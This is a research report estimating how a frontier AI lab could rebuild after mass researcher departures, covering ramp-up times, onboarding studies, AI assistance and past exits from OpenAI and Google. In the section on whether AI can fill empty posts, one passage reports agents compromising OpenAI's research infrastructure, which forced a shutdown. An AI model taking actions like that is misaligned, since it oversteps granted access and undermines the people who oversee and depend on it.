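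If many researchers are waiting for others to leave first, a protest at one lab could quickly spread to several, which would make the losses much harder to replace.

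## How long before a new researcher is fully productive?

A researcher hired from a rival lab can probably do as much as an experienced colleague after three to six months, while a new graduate may need one to two years. These estimates are rough because the frontier labs don't appear to have published figures, and most of the evidence is about software developers, inventors and financial analysts. Learning to run the largest training jobs probably takes longer, because a newcomer has to wait for the lab to start one.

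### The ramp-up curve

A newcomer's output starts near zero, then rises until it levels off at about that of an experienced colleague. Colleagues also spend time answering the newcomer's questions, checking their work and fixing their mistakes, so in the first weeks a team may get less done than if the post were empty.

Suppose a new researcher's output rises in a straight line from zero to normal over a ramp-up of *R* months, while the share of one experienced colleague's time they take up falls steadily from *k* to zero. After *R* × *k*/(1 + *k*) months, the newcomer's output at any given time exceeds the work the colleague is losing. By the end of the ramp-up, the team has lost *R* × (1 + *k*)/2 months of experienced work, compared with having an experienced person in the post from the start.

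If *R* is 12 months and *k* is 25%, the newcomer takes more work from the team than they add during the first ten weeks, and the total loss is seven and a half months of work. Real newcomers probably learn fastest at the beginning, which would make the loss somewhat smaller.

### What a newcomer has to learn

A new researcher must learn the lab's code, which can be untidy at a company that has grown fast. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, described a messy shared codebase and several teams building similar tools without knowing it, according to KnowTechie. The researcher must also learn how to get time on the computing cluster's chips and how to tell a hardware fault from a mistake in an experiment.

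A newcomer who doesn't know the lab's past experiments may spend two weeks testing an idea the lab dropped last year. Newcomers also can't easily tell which parts of a model depend on which others. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Wiblin that adding a safety feature to Gemini means working within hundreds of constraints, and that changing one thing affects others unpredictably.

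Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, so a newcomer needs to find out whom to ask. *Large Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) followed more than 10,000 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022. The new hires' networks of contacts grew steadily but were still well behind those of established staff after six months. Many of the hires worked remotely, so people who share an office may build contacts faster.

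### What studies of software developers found

Software development is the closest field with good measurements. For *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon watched eight recent graduates for a total of 85 hours during their first six months at Microsoft. The graduates could program, write design documents and persist with hard problems. They got stuck on communication, working with others and finding their way around, as well as on technical matters. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), Third Bit's summary of a talk by Begel, attributes their trouble mainly to poor communication.

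Begel and Simon's study of eight graduates is too small to show how long learning normally takes, and most people a frontier lab hires have worked before. It is more useful for showing how colleagues help newcomers. Their chapter in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010) describes a newcomer who couldn't reproduce a bug. A colleague read the bug report with him, saw that it was ambiguous, helped him write to its author and offered to go with him to the author's office. A manual could not have given this help, which took time away from the colleague's own work.

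In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues measured progress on a larger scale, analysing the code records of eight Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers and surveying 411 people who had joined 6 to 13 months earlier. They counted a newcomer as fully productive on reaching the median output of existing staff in the same group. They measured output by how often a developer submitted code and how many lines and files they changed.

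Newcomers caught up on the number of submissions first, then on lines, then on files. Files took about twice as long as submissions, presumably because changing many files at once requires a broad understanding of the product. The study doesn't give the actual durations because Microsoft kept them confidential.

The software researchers Zhou and Mockus found that the number of tasks a developer finished each month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium projects and within 12 months in a large one. When they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured. Developers also took on work that mattered more to customers, the rest of the system and the project's future.

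Companies can therefore give very different answers to the question of how long a newcomer takes, depending on what they measure.

- **First contribution** can come within days or weeks. OpenAI encourages new engineers to release code early, as Ojstersek (2026) learned from the company's head of engineering for ChatGPT. Managers often give newcomers bugs and small features, the tasks that Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, found made up most of the settling-in period at Microsoft.
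- **Normal output** takes from a few months to a year. This is the milestone that ends the ramp-up time.
- **Mastery** takes three years or more. It includes the judgement to take on the most difficult and important work.

Rastogi and colleagues found almost no link between how soon a developer first submitted code and how long they then took to reach normal output. So if a lab announced that its 500 newcomers had all contributed in their first month, that would be very little evidence about its recovery.

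Good preparation shortens the ramp-up somewhat. In the survey by Rastogi and colleagues, 267 people said poor documentation had delayed their first contribution, while 75 said documentation had sped it up. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) draws on a Google survey of more than 3,000 new engineers. The engineers' three main obstacles were unfamiliar technology, poor documentation and difficulty finding experts, according to DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*. Starting remotely during the pandemic delayed them by three to six weeks, which is noticeable but small compared with a ramp-up of several months.

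### Brooks's law

Hiring more people can also slow down existing staff. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law.

Brooks gave an example of three programmers who have two months left to do nine person-months of work. Their manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. In that month the other two programmers complete two person-months of work, leaving seven for the team of five. Redividing tasks planned for three people and doing extra testing add more work, so the project finishes about as late as if nobody had joined.

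Adding researchers also increases the need for communication. If everyone in a group of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Five people make 10 pairs, 20 make 190 and 1,000 make 499,500.

Organisations avoid most of this by dividing people into teams. If the example lab's 1,000 researchers work in 200 teams of five, and only the team leaders coordinate across teams, there are 2,000 pairs within teams and 19,900 pairs of leaders, together about 4% of all possible pairs. Brooks called his own law a great oversimplification. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. People who join early enough can make up for the time spent training them.

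The law also applies less to work that people can do separately. Fifty experimenters can test 50 ideas on small models without talking much. But the engineers running a large training job all work on the same system, and one engineer's change can break another's work.

A lab recovering from a mass departure also differs from Brooks's late project because it is only returning to its old size, so it will not need more coordination than before. But it has to rebuild most of its working relationships. If 10 of 20 engineers leave, only 45 of the original 190 pairs of colleagues remain, a loss of about three quarters. If 16 leave, six pairs remain.

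### How well skill travels between employers

An expert who changes employers leaves behind colleagues and systems that contributed to their success. *Can They Take It With Them?*, by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, examines how much this matters for financial analysts. Analysts were a good test because they seemed to need little from their employers, and an annual magazine ranking based on investors' votes publicly measured each one's performance. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda, under the same title, used data on investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

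As a group, star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. Those who moved between equally capable firms recovered after two years, while those who moved to a better firm or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

The result should worry a lab that plans to hire stars one at a time. A lab that has just lost half its researchers may be less capable than the one a recruit is leaving, and analysts did worst after moves to less capable firms. But the comparison is imperfect, because an analyst's ranking depends partly on a bank's clients and sales staff, whereas a researcher who knows how to fix an unstable training run can use much of that knowledge on another lab's chips. The stars who moved may also have differed from those who stayed. Some may have left because their performance was about to slip, and those whose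 colleagues followed them may have been better leaders.

Research on inventors avoids part of this problem by using events nobody chose. In *Team-specific capital and innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) examined what happened to American inventors after a co-inventor died at 60 or younger. They matched 4,714 inventors who died with similar inventors who did not, and compared the later careers of the two groups' collaborators. After eight years, the collaborators of those who died earned 4% less than the other group, and their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was 15% lower.

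Most of the loss came from joint work that could no longer happen, and it was larger for people who had worked together closely. Other employees of the same firm did not show a similar effect. Partnerships also became more valuable with shared experience, rather than depending on whether two people suited each other from the start. This is fairly good news for a lab with many newcomers, who can build such partnerships by working together. But that takes several projects, and the lab can't speed it up much by spending more money.

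A lab can avoid some of this delay by hiring people who already work together. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This strengthens the case for buying a start-up's training team, provided its members stay.

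### Hiring from a rival, a university or a degree course

The table applies these findings to three kinds of newcomer. The ramp-up times are judgements based mainly on the few months to a year that Zhou and Mockus found for software developers. The last column uses the formula above and assumes that each newcomer takes up a quarter of a colleague's time at first.

| Newcomer | Main things to learn | Ramp-up time | Experienced work lost |
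|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher from a rival lab | The lab's code, past experiments and people | 3–6 months | 2–4 months |
| Academic researcher | The same, plus large-scale training and shared engineering | 6–12 months | 4–8 months |
| New graduate | The same, plus how to choose and finish projects in a team | 12–24 months | 8–15 months |

The advantage of experience may be smaller than the table suggests. At Microsoft, Rastogi and colleagues found that experienced hires took about 20% longer than beginners to submit their first code, and about 22% longer to reach normal output, measured in files changed. The experienced hires may have received harder tasks, but the result suggests that even skilled people need time to learn a new employer's systems. In a second paper, *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2017), Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues found that former interns started better than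 other newcomers, though their advantage shrank with time. Former employees who returned to a lab would probably have a similar head start.

Accounts from inside the labs suggest that outsiders can learn the technical side quickly. Nick Joseph, who led pre-training at Anthropic, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2024 that experienced software engineers could learn the machine learning they needed "very quickly". He also said that a surprising number of his colleagues were former theoretical physicists who had spent some months becoming good programmers before they joined. Joseph was encouraging listeners to apply, so he had a reason to be optimistic. But the company's hiring supports his claim, since only about half of its technical staff had previously worked in machine learning, according to Anthropic's *Join the team*.

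Joseph also said that thinking of a new model architecture might take an hour, building it a week and analysing the results a few days. An engineer can therefore help with building, the longest part of the work, before learning to choose good ideas. An academic may have good ideas but little practice in writing code that runs on thousands of chips.

Labs also manage with few long-serving staff. French-Owen spent just over a year at OpenAI while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, and by the time French-Owen left was among the 30% who had been there longest, according to Willison's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). KnowTechie reports that French-Owen's team of about 17 built and launched the programming tool Codex in seven weeks. OpenAI's reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's interview with former OpenAI researcher Ashvin Nair (2025).

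Newcomers can therefore make up most of a productive lab. But OpenAI had kept many of the people who built its systems, and they could teach the newcomers. The example lab would have the same mix of old and new staff only in teams that had lost few people.

### Waiting for a training run

Some skills depend on events that happen only once or twice a year, such as a final training run. A newcomer can practise on the many small models that labs run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long process of experiments at various scales. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks, and someone who has never seen one may not recognise it.

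An employee of the research group Epoch AI, commenting on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, said that the largest training runs often took up to 90 days and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expected them to stop growing at about nine months, because beyond that a lab would get a better model by starting later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI also notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

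Suppose a lab spends two months preparing a run, three months training the model, and two months refining and testing it, then starts again. Someone who joins on the first day of this seven-month cycle sees a full cycle in seven months, but someone who joins a day later needs almost 14. The average is one and a half cycles, or about ten and a half months. If training takes six months instead of three, the average is 15 months.

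Labs can shorten the wait by running several projects at once, and a newcomer who joins halfway through a training run still learns a lot. But a lab that has lost most of its training engineers may have to postpone its next run, which also delays the newcomers' chance to learn from it. Engineers hired from a rival have an advantage, since many have already been through a full cycle.

### Who does the teaching

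How much time experienced staff spend teaching depends on how many of them remain on each team. If each newcomer at first takes up a quarter of a colleague's time, a team with equal numbers of experienced and new members loses a quarter of its experienced members' time. This is a serious loss, but the team can still work.

The team of 20 that ran the largest training jobs would find it much harder to train replacements. If its four remaining engineers had to teach 16 newcomers at once, each would have four pupils and no time for anything else. The load is lighter if the newcomers arrive evenly over about eight months and need a year to become fully productive. When the last one arrives, the 16 have been there for four months on average, and each still takes up about a sixth of a colleague's time. Teaching them all then takes up about two thirds of the four engineers' time.

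The engineers could reduce this load by teaching in groups or recording what they know, and AI systems may be able to answer many of the newcomers' questions. The newcomers can also teach one another. Developers in the survey by Rastogi and colleagues said they got the most help from people who had recently learned the job themselves. The lab may therefore do best to start with four or five newcomers, teach them thoroughly and have them help train the rest, even if this leaves some posts empty for longer.

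## Can AI systems shorten the time a newcomer needs?

AI systems can probably shorten the time an experienced recruit needs to become productive by about a third, mainly by answering questions that colleagues used to answer. They help new graduates less, because new graduates still have to learn which experiments are worth running. AI systems can also do some of the departed researchers' work, but the lab was already using them before anyone left, which limits how much this helps it recover.

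### Four kinds of help

An AI agent can read a piece of training code and explain to a newcomer how it works. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Another depended on their team 80% less than before, but called the remaining 20% crucial. Participants volunteered and were not anonymous, so they may have been too positive about their employer's product.

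OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers evidence that depends less on opinion. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main technical support channels. Attendance has also fallen this year at the office hours several teams set up for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. A lab that has just lost many of its experts would benefit greatly if its researchers needed less help from colleagues.

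To answer such questions, an agent needs permission to read the code and some written explanation of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of new data scientists who give Claude their team's entire codebase. Claude finds the files that describe the code and explains which data sources feed which reports. Questions about past experiments are harder, because the agent also needs the results of failed runs and the reasons for dropping them. Anthropic's interviewees described a "cold start problem", in which an engineer knows so much unwritten detail about the team's code that doing a task is quicker than explaining it to Claude. If that engineer leaves in a mass departure, neither the newcomer nor Claude has the information.

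Agents can also write code in a system that the newcomer doesn't yet know. One Anthropic engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface this way and said they could not have done it alone. To do this, an agent needs access to the lab's computers and a way to test its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the cause, and confirmed a fix in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. A crash is easy to recognise, but a training run that is slowly learning less than it should gives no such clear signal, and a newcomer might not know to ask about it.

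Automated review gives newcomers quick corrections without taking up a colleague's time. An AI reviewer at Anthropic reads proposed changes to the company's code before they go in, using only the change and the surrounding code. When the company tested it on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It would have missed the rest, so people still have to check important work. They also can't rely on it to notice when a bug-free experiment tests the wrong thing.

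An AI system could also interview departing researchers and turn their answers into notes for their successors. If 500 researchers each spent an eight-hour day on this, the lab would have 4,000 hours of interviews without using any of their colleagues' time. However, people who resign in protest may not want to help the lab recover, and a lab worried about leaks may cut off their access the day they resign.

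Records that researchers create as they work are probably more dependable. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, so researchers now write down many of their intentions as instructions to an agent. Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of such work for its staff study. If a lab keeps its transcripts and lets new staff search them, a successor can find out why someone changed a setting two years ago.

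### How much sooner do newcomers perform?

The clearest measurement comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

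Workers who started using the assistant later also benefited. Those who got it in their fifth month were resolving about 3.2 issues an hour by their tenth, compared with 2.6 for those who never had it, according to a chart in NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested in their 2023 working paper that the assistant was passing the best workers' methods on to newer ones.

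A lab's best researchers would be harder for AI to copy than support workers, who have many similar conversations and usually learn within minutes whether they have solved the problem. A researcher may wait weeks for a result, and a lab has far fewer examples of good research decisions for AI to learn from. A lab should therefore not expect AI to cut a new researcher's ramp-up from six months to two.

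Software development is a closer comparison. Cui and colleagues ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by 26%. Junior developers gained 21–40% and senior developers 7–16%, according to *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) says the same experiments showed little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their codebase.

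These gains overstate how much AI shortens ramp-up, because newcomers' colleagues have AI too. Suppose a newcomer halfway through a 12-month ramp-up does half as much as an experienced colleague. If AI raises the newcomer's output by 30% and the colleague's by 10%, the newcomer now does 59% as much as the colleague, which puts them only about one month ahead of where they would be without AI. Junior developers are also not necessarily new to their company, so the effect on newcomers could be larger or smaller.

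Trials by METR show how much familiarity with a project matters. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they could use AI. These developers already knew the things a newcomer would have had to ask about. When METR repeated the experiment later that year with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and newly recruited participants were 4% faster, though neither result clearly ruled out a slowdown.

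METR (2026) considers even these newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI now speeds up experienced people as much as newcomers, both will do more work but newcomers will take just as long to catch up.

The best recent measurement of onboarding comes from Microsoft. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI tool called FirstMate cut the time until a new engineer's first code submission by 65%. The tool set up the engineer's computer, found documents and explained how the code was organised, tasks that had delayed new hires for days or weeks. If those tasks used to take two weeks, the tool saved nine days, which is only about 5% of a six-month ramp-up.

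A faster start may have lasting benefits. In another experiment at Microsoft, an organisation of about 4,000 developers gave new hires a trivial first task. These hires submitted their first code 30% sooner than a control group and made 23% more submissions over their first year. This seems to conflict with Rastogi and colleagues' finding that developers who submitted code sooner did not reach normal output much sooner, but they compared developers who happened to start at different speeds, whereas this organisation changed how people started. Houck and colleagues give few details of the experiment, and more submissions don't always mean more useful work.

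### Output comes before judgement

AI can help people finish a task without learning much from it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks, modelled on exercises that companies give new engineers, using a programming library the developers had never used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

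The developers with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways the developers used the assistant.

| How the developer used AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
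| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked for explanations learned much more and took only a few minutes longer than those who had the assistant do everything. A lab could therefore avoid some of the damage by telling newcomers to ask why the code works. But each row describes only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have learned more anyway. The experiment also used an old chat assistant and lasted about an hour, while ramp-up takes months.

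Two other studies suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on who uses it and why. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website from 2018 to 2025. Most users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to teams for two elite competitions. People who expect to be tested without AI may use it to practise rather than to avoid practising. Frontier labs hire many people with ability similar to these competitors', but new employees don't usually have to pass an exam without AI.

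New researchers will still have AI after the ramp-up, so it may not matter much if they can't write the code without it. But they do need to give an agent sensible instructions and notice when it has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, using an AI model to rate how well each user understood the task. Novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

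Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which is encouraging for a lab with hundreds of experimenters to replace. New hires can get most of the benefit from agents once they have a working knowledge of the lab's systems, long before they master them. But dealing with trouble is a large part of running a big training run, and in sessions that ran into trouble, experts achieved a verified success 15% of the time and novices only 4%.

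Producing more code also doesn't mean finishing more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. The 802 developers doubled it, and the company did not reverse a larger share of their changes, but somebody has to review all that code. In another 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

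After a mass departure, newcomers who use AI could add to the workload of the people who stayed. If 16 new training engineers each propose three times as many changes as newcomers once did, the same four experienced engineers have to decide which changes are safe to use.

### Can AI fill the empty posts?

If AI systems can do some of the departed researchers' work, a lab doesn't need to replace everyone. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human researchers.

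eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents may spend hours on work that nobody would otherwise have done. They also need supervision. Over the previous six months, someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A lab that has lost half its researchers can start as many automated interns as its chips allow, but it has fewer people to direct them.

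Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more each researcher at Anthropic now gets done. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, and AI multiplies their code output by *M*, then in a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of *M*<sup>*β*</sup>. If *β* is one half and *M* is 8, that factor is about 2.8.

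Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, because some AI-written code is long-winded or barely useful. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Even a large productivity gain from AI doesn't make up for departed researchers if they had the same AI before they left. If AI makes every researcher 2.5 times as productive, 500 researchers still do half as much as 1,000 did. AI speeds up recovery only if it improves while the lab is hiring, or if the remaining researchers can use the departed researchers' share of the computing. After losing half its researchers, the lab has twice as many chips per remaining researcher, so each can run more agents and experiments. But people's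 attention already limited what Anthropic's agents could produce, so the remaining researchers could probably use only part of the extra capacity well.

Improvement in AI systems during the hiring period may therefore help more. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. A lab that takes a year to hire replacements would have much better agents by the end of that year, and might leave some posts empty. Its rivals would have better agents too, so it could regain its old capacity and still be behind them.

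Agents are most likely to cover the work of experimenters. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude-based agents the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized production models.

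Agents are also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another Claude model judged the suggestions from Anthropic's best model in April 2026 to be better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for its best model the previous November. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when researchers had made a poor choice, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do.

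People still choose research priorities and decide which results to trust and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning was only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced. AI can therefore reduce the number of experimenters a lab has to hire, but those posts were already the easiest to fill. AI does much less to ease the shortage of people who choose research directions.

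A lab with models that could replace all its researchers could recover from any departure by buying more computing, if it could afford to. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that could replace its entire research staff at roughly competitive cost, within a factor of five. The policy also refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress, probably because of automated research.

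In April 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was well short of a doubling and came from engineering rather than research judgement. Labs have released stronger models since then, so that assessment may already understate what AI can do. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A lab that relies on agents to do departed researchers' work can also lose those agents suddenly. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. If agents had been covering for 500 departed researchers, a similar shutdown would have stopped much of the lab's remaining work, and the lab would have had half as many people to investigate.

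### Which stages get shorter

The table adjusts the earlier ramp-up estimates for AI. The new times are judgements, which assume that newcomers get oriented and write code faster but learn to choose and finish projects only slightly faster. The last column assumes that AI answers half of a newcomer's questions, so the newcomer at first takes up an eighth of a colleague's time instead of a quarter.

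| Newcomer | Ramp-up without AI | Ramp-up with AI | Experienced work lost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher from a rival lab | 3–6 months | 2–4 months | 1–2 months |
| Academic researcher | 6–12 months | 4–9 months | 2–5 months |
| New graduate | 12–24 months | 10–24 months | 6–14 months |

Graduates gain least in the table, although junior developers gained most in the experiments, because those experiments counted completed tasks. A graduate who has AI do everything may complete many tasks in the first year and still judge research experiments poorly at the end of it.

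AI may help more by reducing the time experienced engineers spend teaching than by shortening newcomers' ramp-up. When four experienced engineers had to train 16 newcomers, they spent about two thirds of their time teaching. If AI answers half of the newcomers' questions, the engineers spend only about a third of their time teaching and have twice as much left to run training jobs and interview candidates.

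AI does almost nothing to shorten notice periods, non-competes or visa waits, and it can't persuade someone to join a lab they distrust. It also can't make a three-month training run happen sooner for a newcomer who needs to see one, though an agent could explain the records of earlier runs.

AI systems may even slow the rebuilding of teams. Several Anthropic employees said they now worked less with colleagues, and one called each small favour they asked of Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". This may do little harm in an established team, where people already know one another. Most people in a team of newcomers don't yet have those relationships, so managers may want them to take some questions to a colleague even when Claude could answer faster.

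## How did AI labs fare after losing or rebuilding research teams?

AI labs that lost famous researchers have usually released a model about as good as their rivals' best within a few months. This is weak evidence that they had recovered, because they had done much of the work on those models before the departures. The large labs also lost only a small share of their research staff each time, so these cases are better evidence about losing leaders than about losing half of a lab's researchers.

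### Why a departure takes months to show

If a lab spreads its work evenly over a training cycle of *C* months and releases a model *m* months after a departure, the share of the work done before the departure is (*C* − *m*)/*C*. With the seven-month cycle used earlier, the old team did about 70% of the work on a model released two months after someone left.

After a researcher leaves, it takes 7 to 14 months for a model made entirely without them to appear, the same time a newcomer needs to see a full cycle. Research ideas last even longer, since a method developed two years ago may still go into next year's model.

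Labs sometimes release work after researchers who contributed to it have left. OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, lists Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish as authors, though both had left months earlier to found Anthropic. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, four months after Ilya Sutskever resigned, and the model's credits name him as a foundational contributor.

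New hires also take months to make a visible difference, so a lab can recruit excellent people in January and still release a poor model in June. If a lab delays a model because researchers left, outsiders may not notice, because they rarely know the original schedule.

### OpenAI's losses

Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of senior researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) names eight of them, including Dario Amodei, who ran research; Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how models improve with size; and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Six of the eight were among that paper's 31 authors, so OpenAI lost about a fifth of the people credited with its most important model. It probably lost a smaller share of its research staff as a whole.

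OpenAI's Codex reached programmers through GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in June 2021, four months after the last of the group left. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 came 25 months after the last departure, so OpenAI's remaining and newly hired staff must have done most of the work on it.

Weak competition helped OpenAI. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but was slow to turn it into a product. Noam Shazeer left Google the first time because of that delay, according to *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). In 2026, a lab that took two years to produce its next major model would fall far behind. OpenAI also had computing power from Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019.

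OpenAI came much closer to a mass departure in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated Altman after five days, and almost everyone stayed. OpenAI released GPT-4o six months later, but the release isn't evidence of how fast it could have hired, because it hadn't had to replace anyone.

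If the 700 had left, the remaining 70 would each have had to hire ten replacements. On the earlier assumptions about interviewing time, that would have taken almost two years. The board may have concluded that it couldn't rebuild the company, but investors were also pressing it to bring Altman back. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

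OpenAI lost senior staff a few at a time in 2024. Jan Leike and Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned in May. Co-founder John Schulman left in August, chief technology officer Mira Murati in September, and research vice-president Lilian Weng in November. Fletcher and Khan trace these exits to the 2023 crisis, which exposed a conflict between Altman, who was expanding the business fast, and colleagues who wanted more caution.

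OpenAI lost a far larger share of its safety researchers than of its other staff. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by former employee Daniel Kokotajlo that about 30 people had worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems and about 16 remained by August. Kokotajlo said they had given up individually rather than leaving together. OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees at the time, according to press reports. If a third of them did research, the roughly 14 departures were about 2.5% of its research staff.

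OpenAI promoted Jakub Pachocki to replace Sutskever. It closed the superalignment team that Sutskever and Leike had led, and some of the remaining members moved to other teams. It kept hiring and had about 3,000 employees a year later.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 came nine months after Weng left, so it is a better test than o1 of what the company could do without these people. GPT-5 kept OpenAI among the leaders only for a while. SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, wrote that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world in November 2025 and led Altman to declare a "code red".

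That was 12 months after Weng's departure, about when one would expect the losses of 2024 to show. Those losses may have helped Google catch up, but Google also had far more money than OpenAI and designed its own chips, so it might have caught up anyway.

### Google in 2026

A few months later, in June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, left for Anthropic. McCann (2026) reported in *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* that Jonas Adler, who worked on coding for Gemini, and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on its pre-training, were also preparing to leave for Anthropic.

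On 5 August four more senior people left to found a start-up called Discovery Loop: Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's technical co-leads (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind but stayed as its chair.

The eight people who left made up 0.4% of Google DeepMind's research staff if the lab has 2,000, which is probably an underestimate. Google gave Hassabis's operational duties, including Gemini 4, to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years. Promoting an insider fills the top post at once and leaves a vacancy lower down, where there are more candidates.

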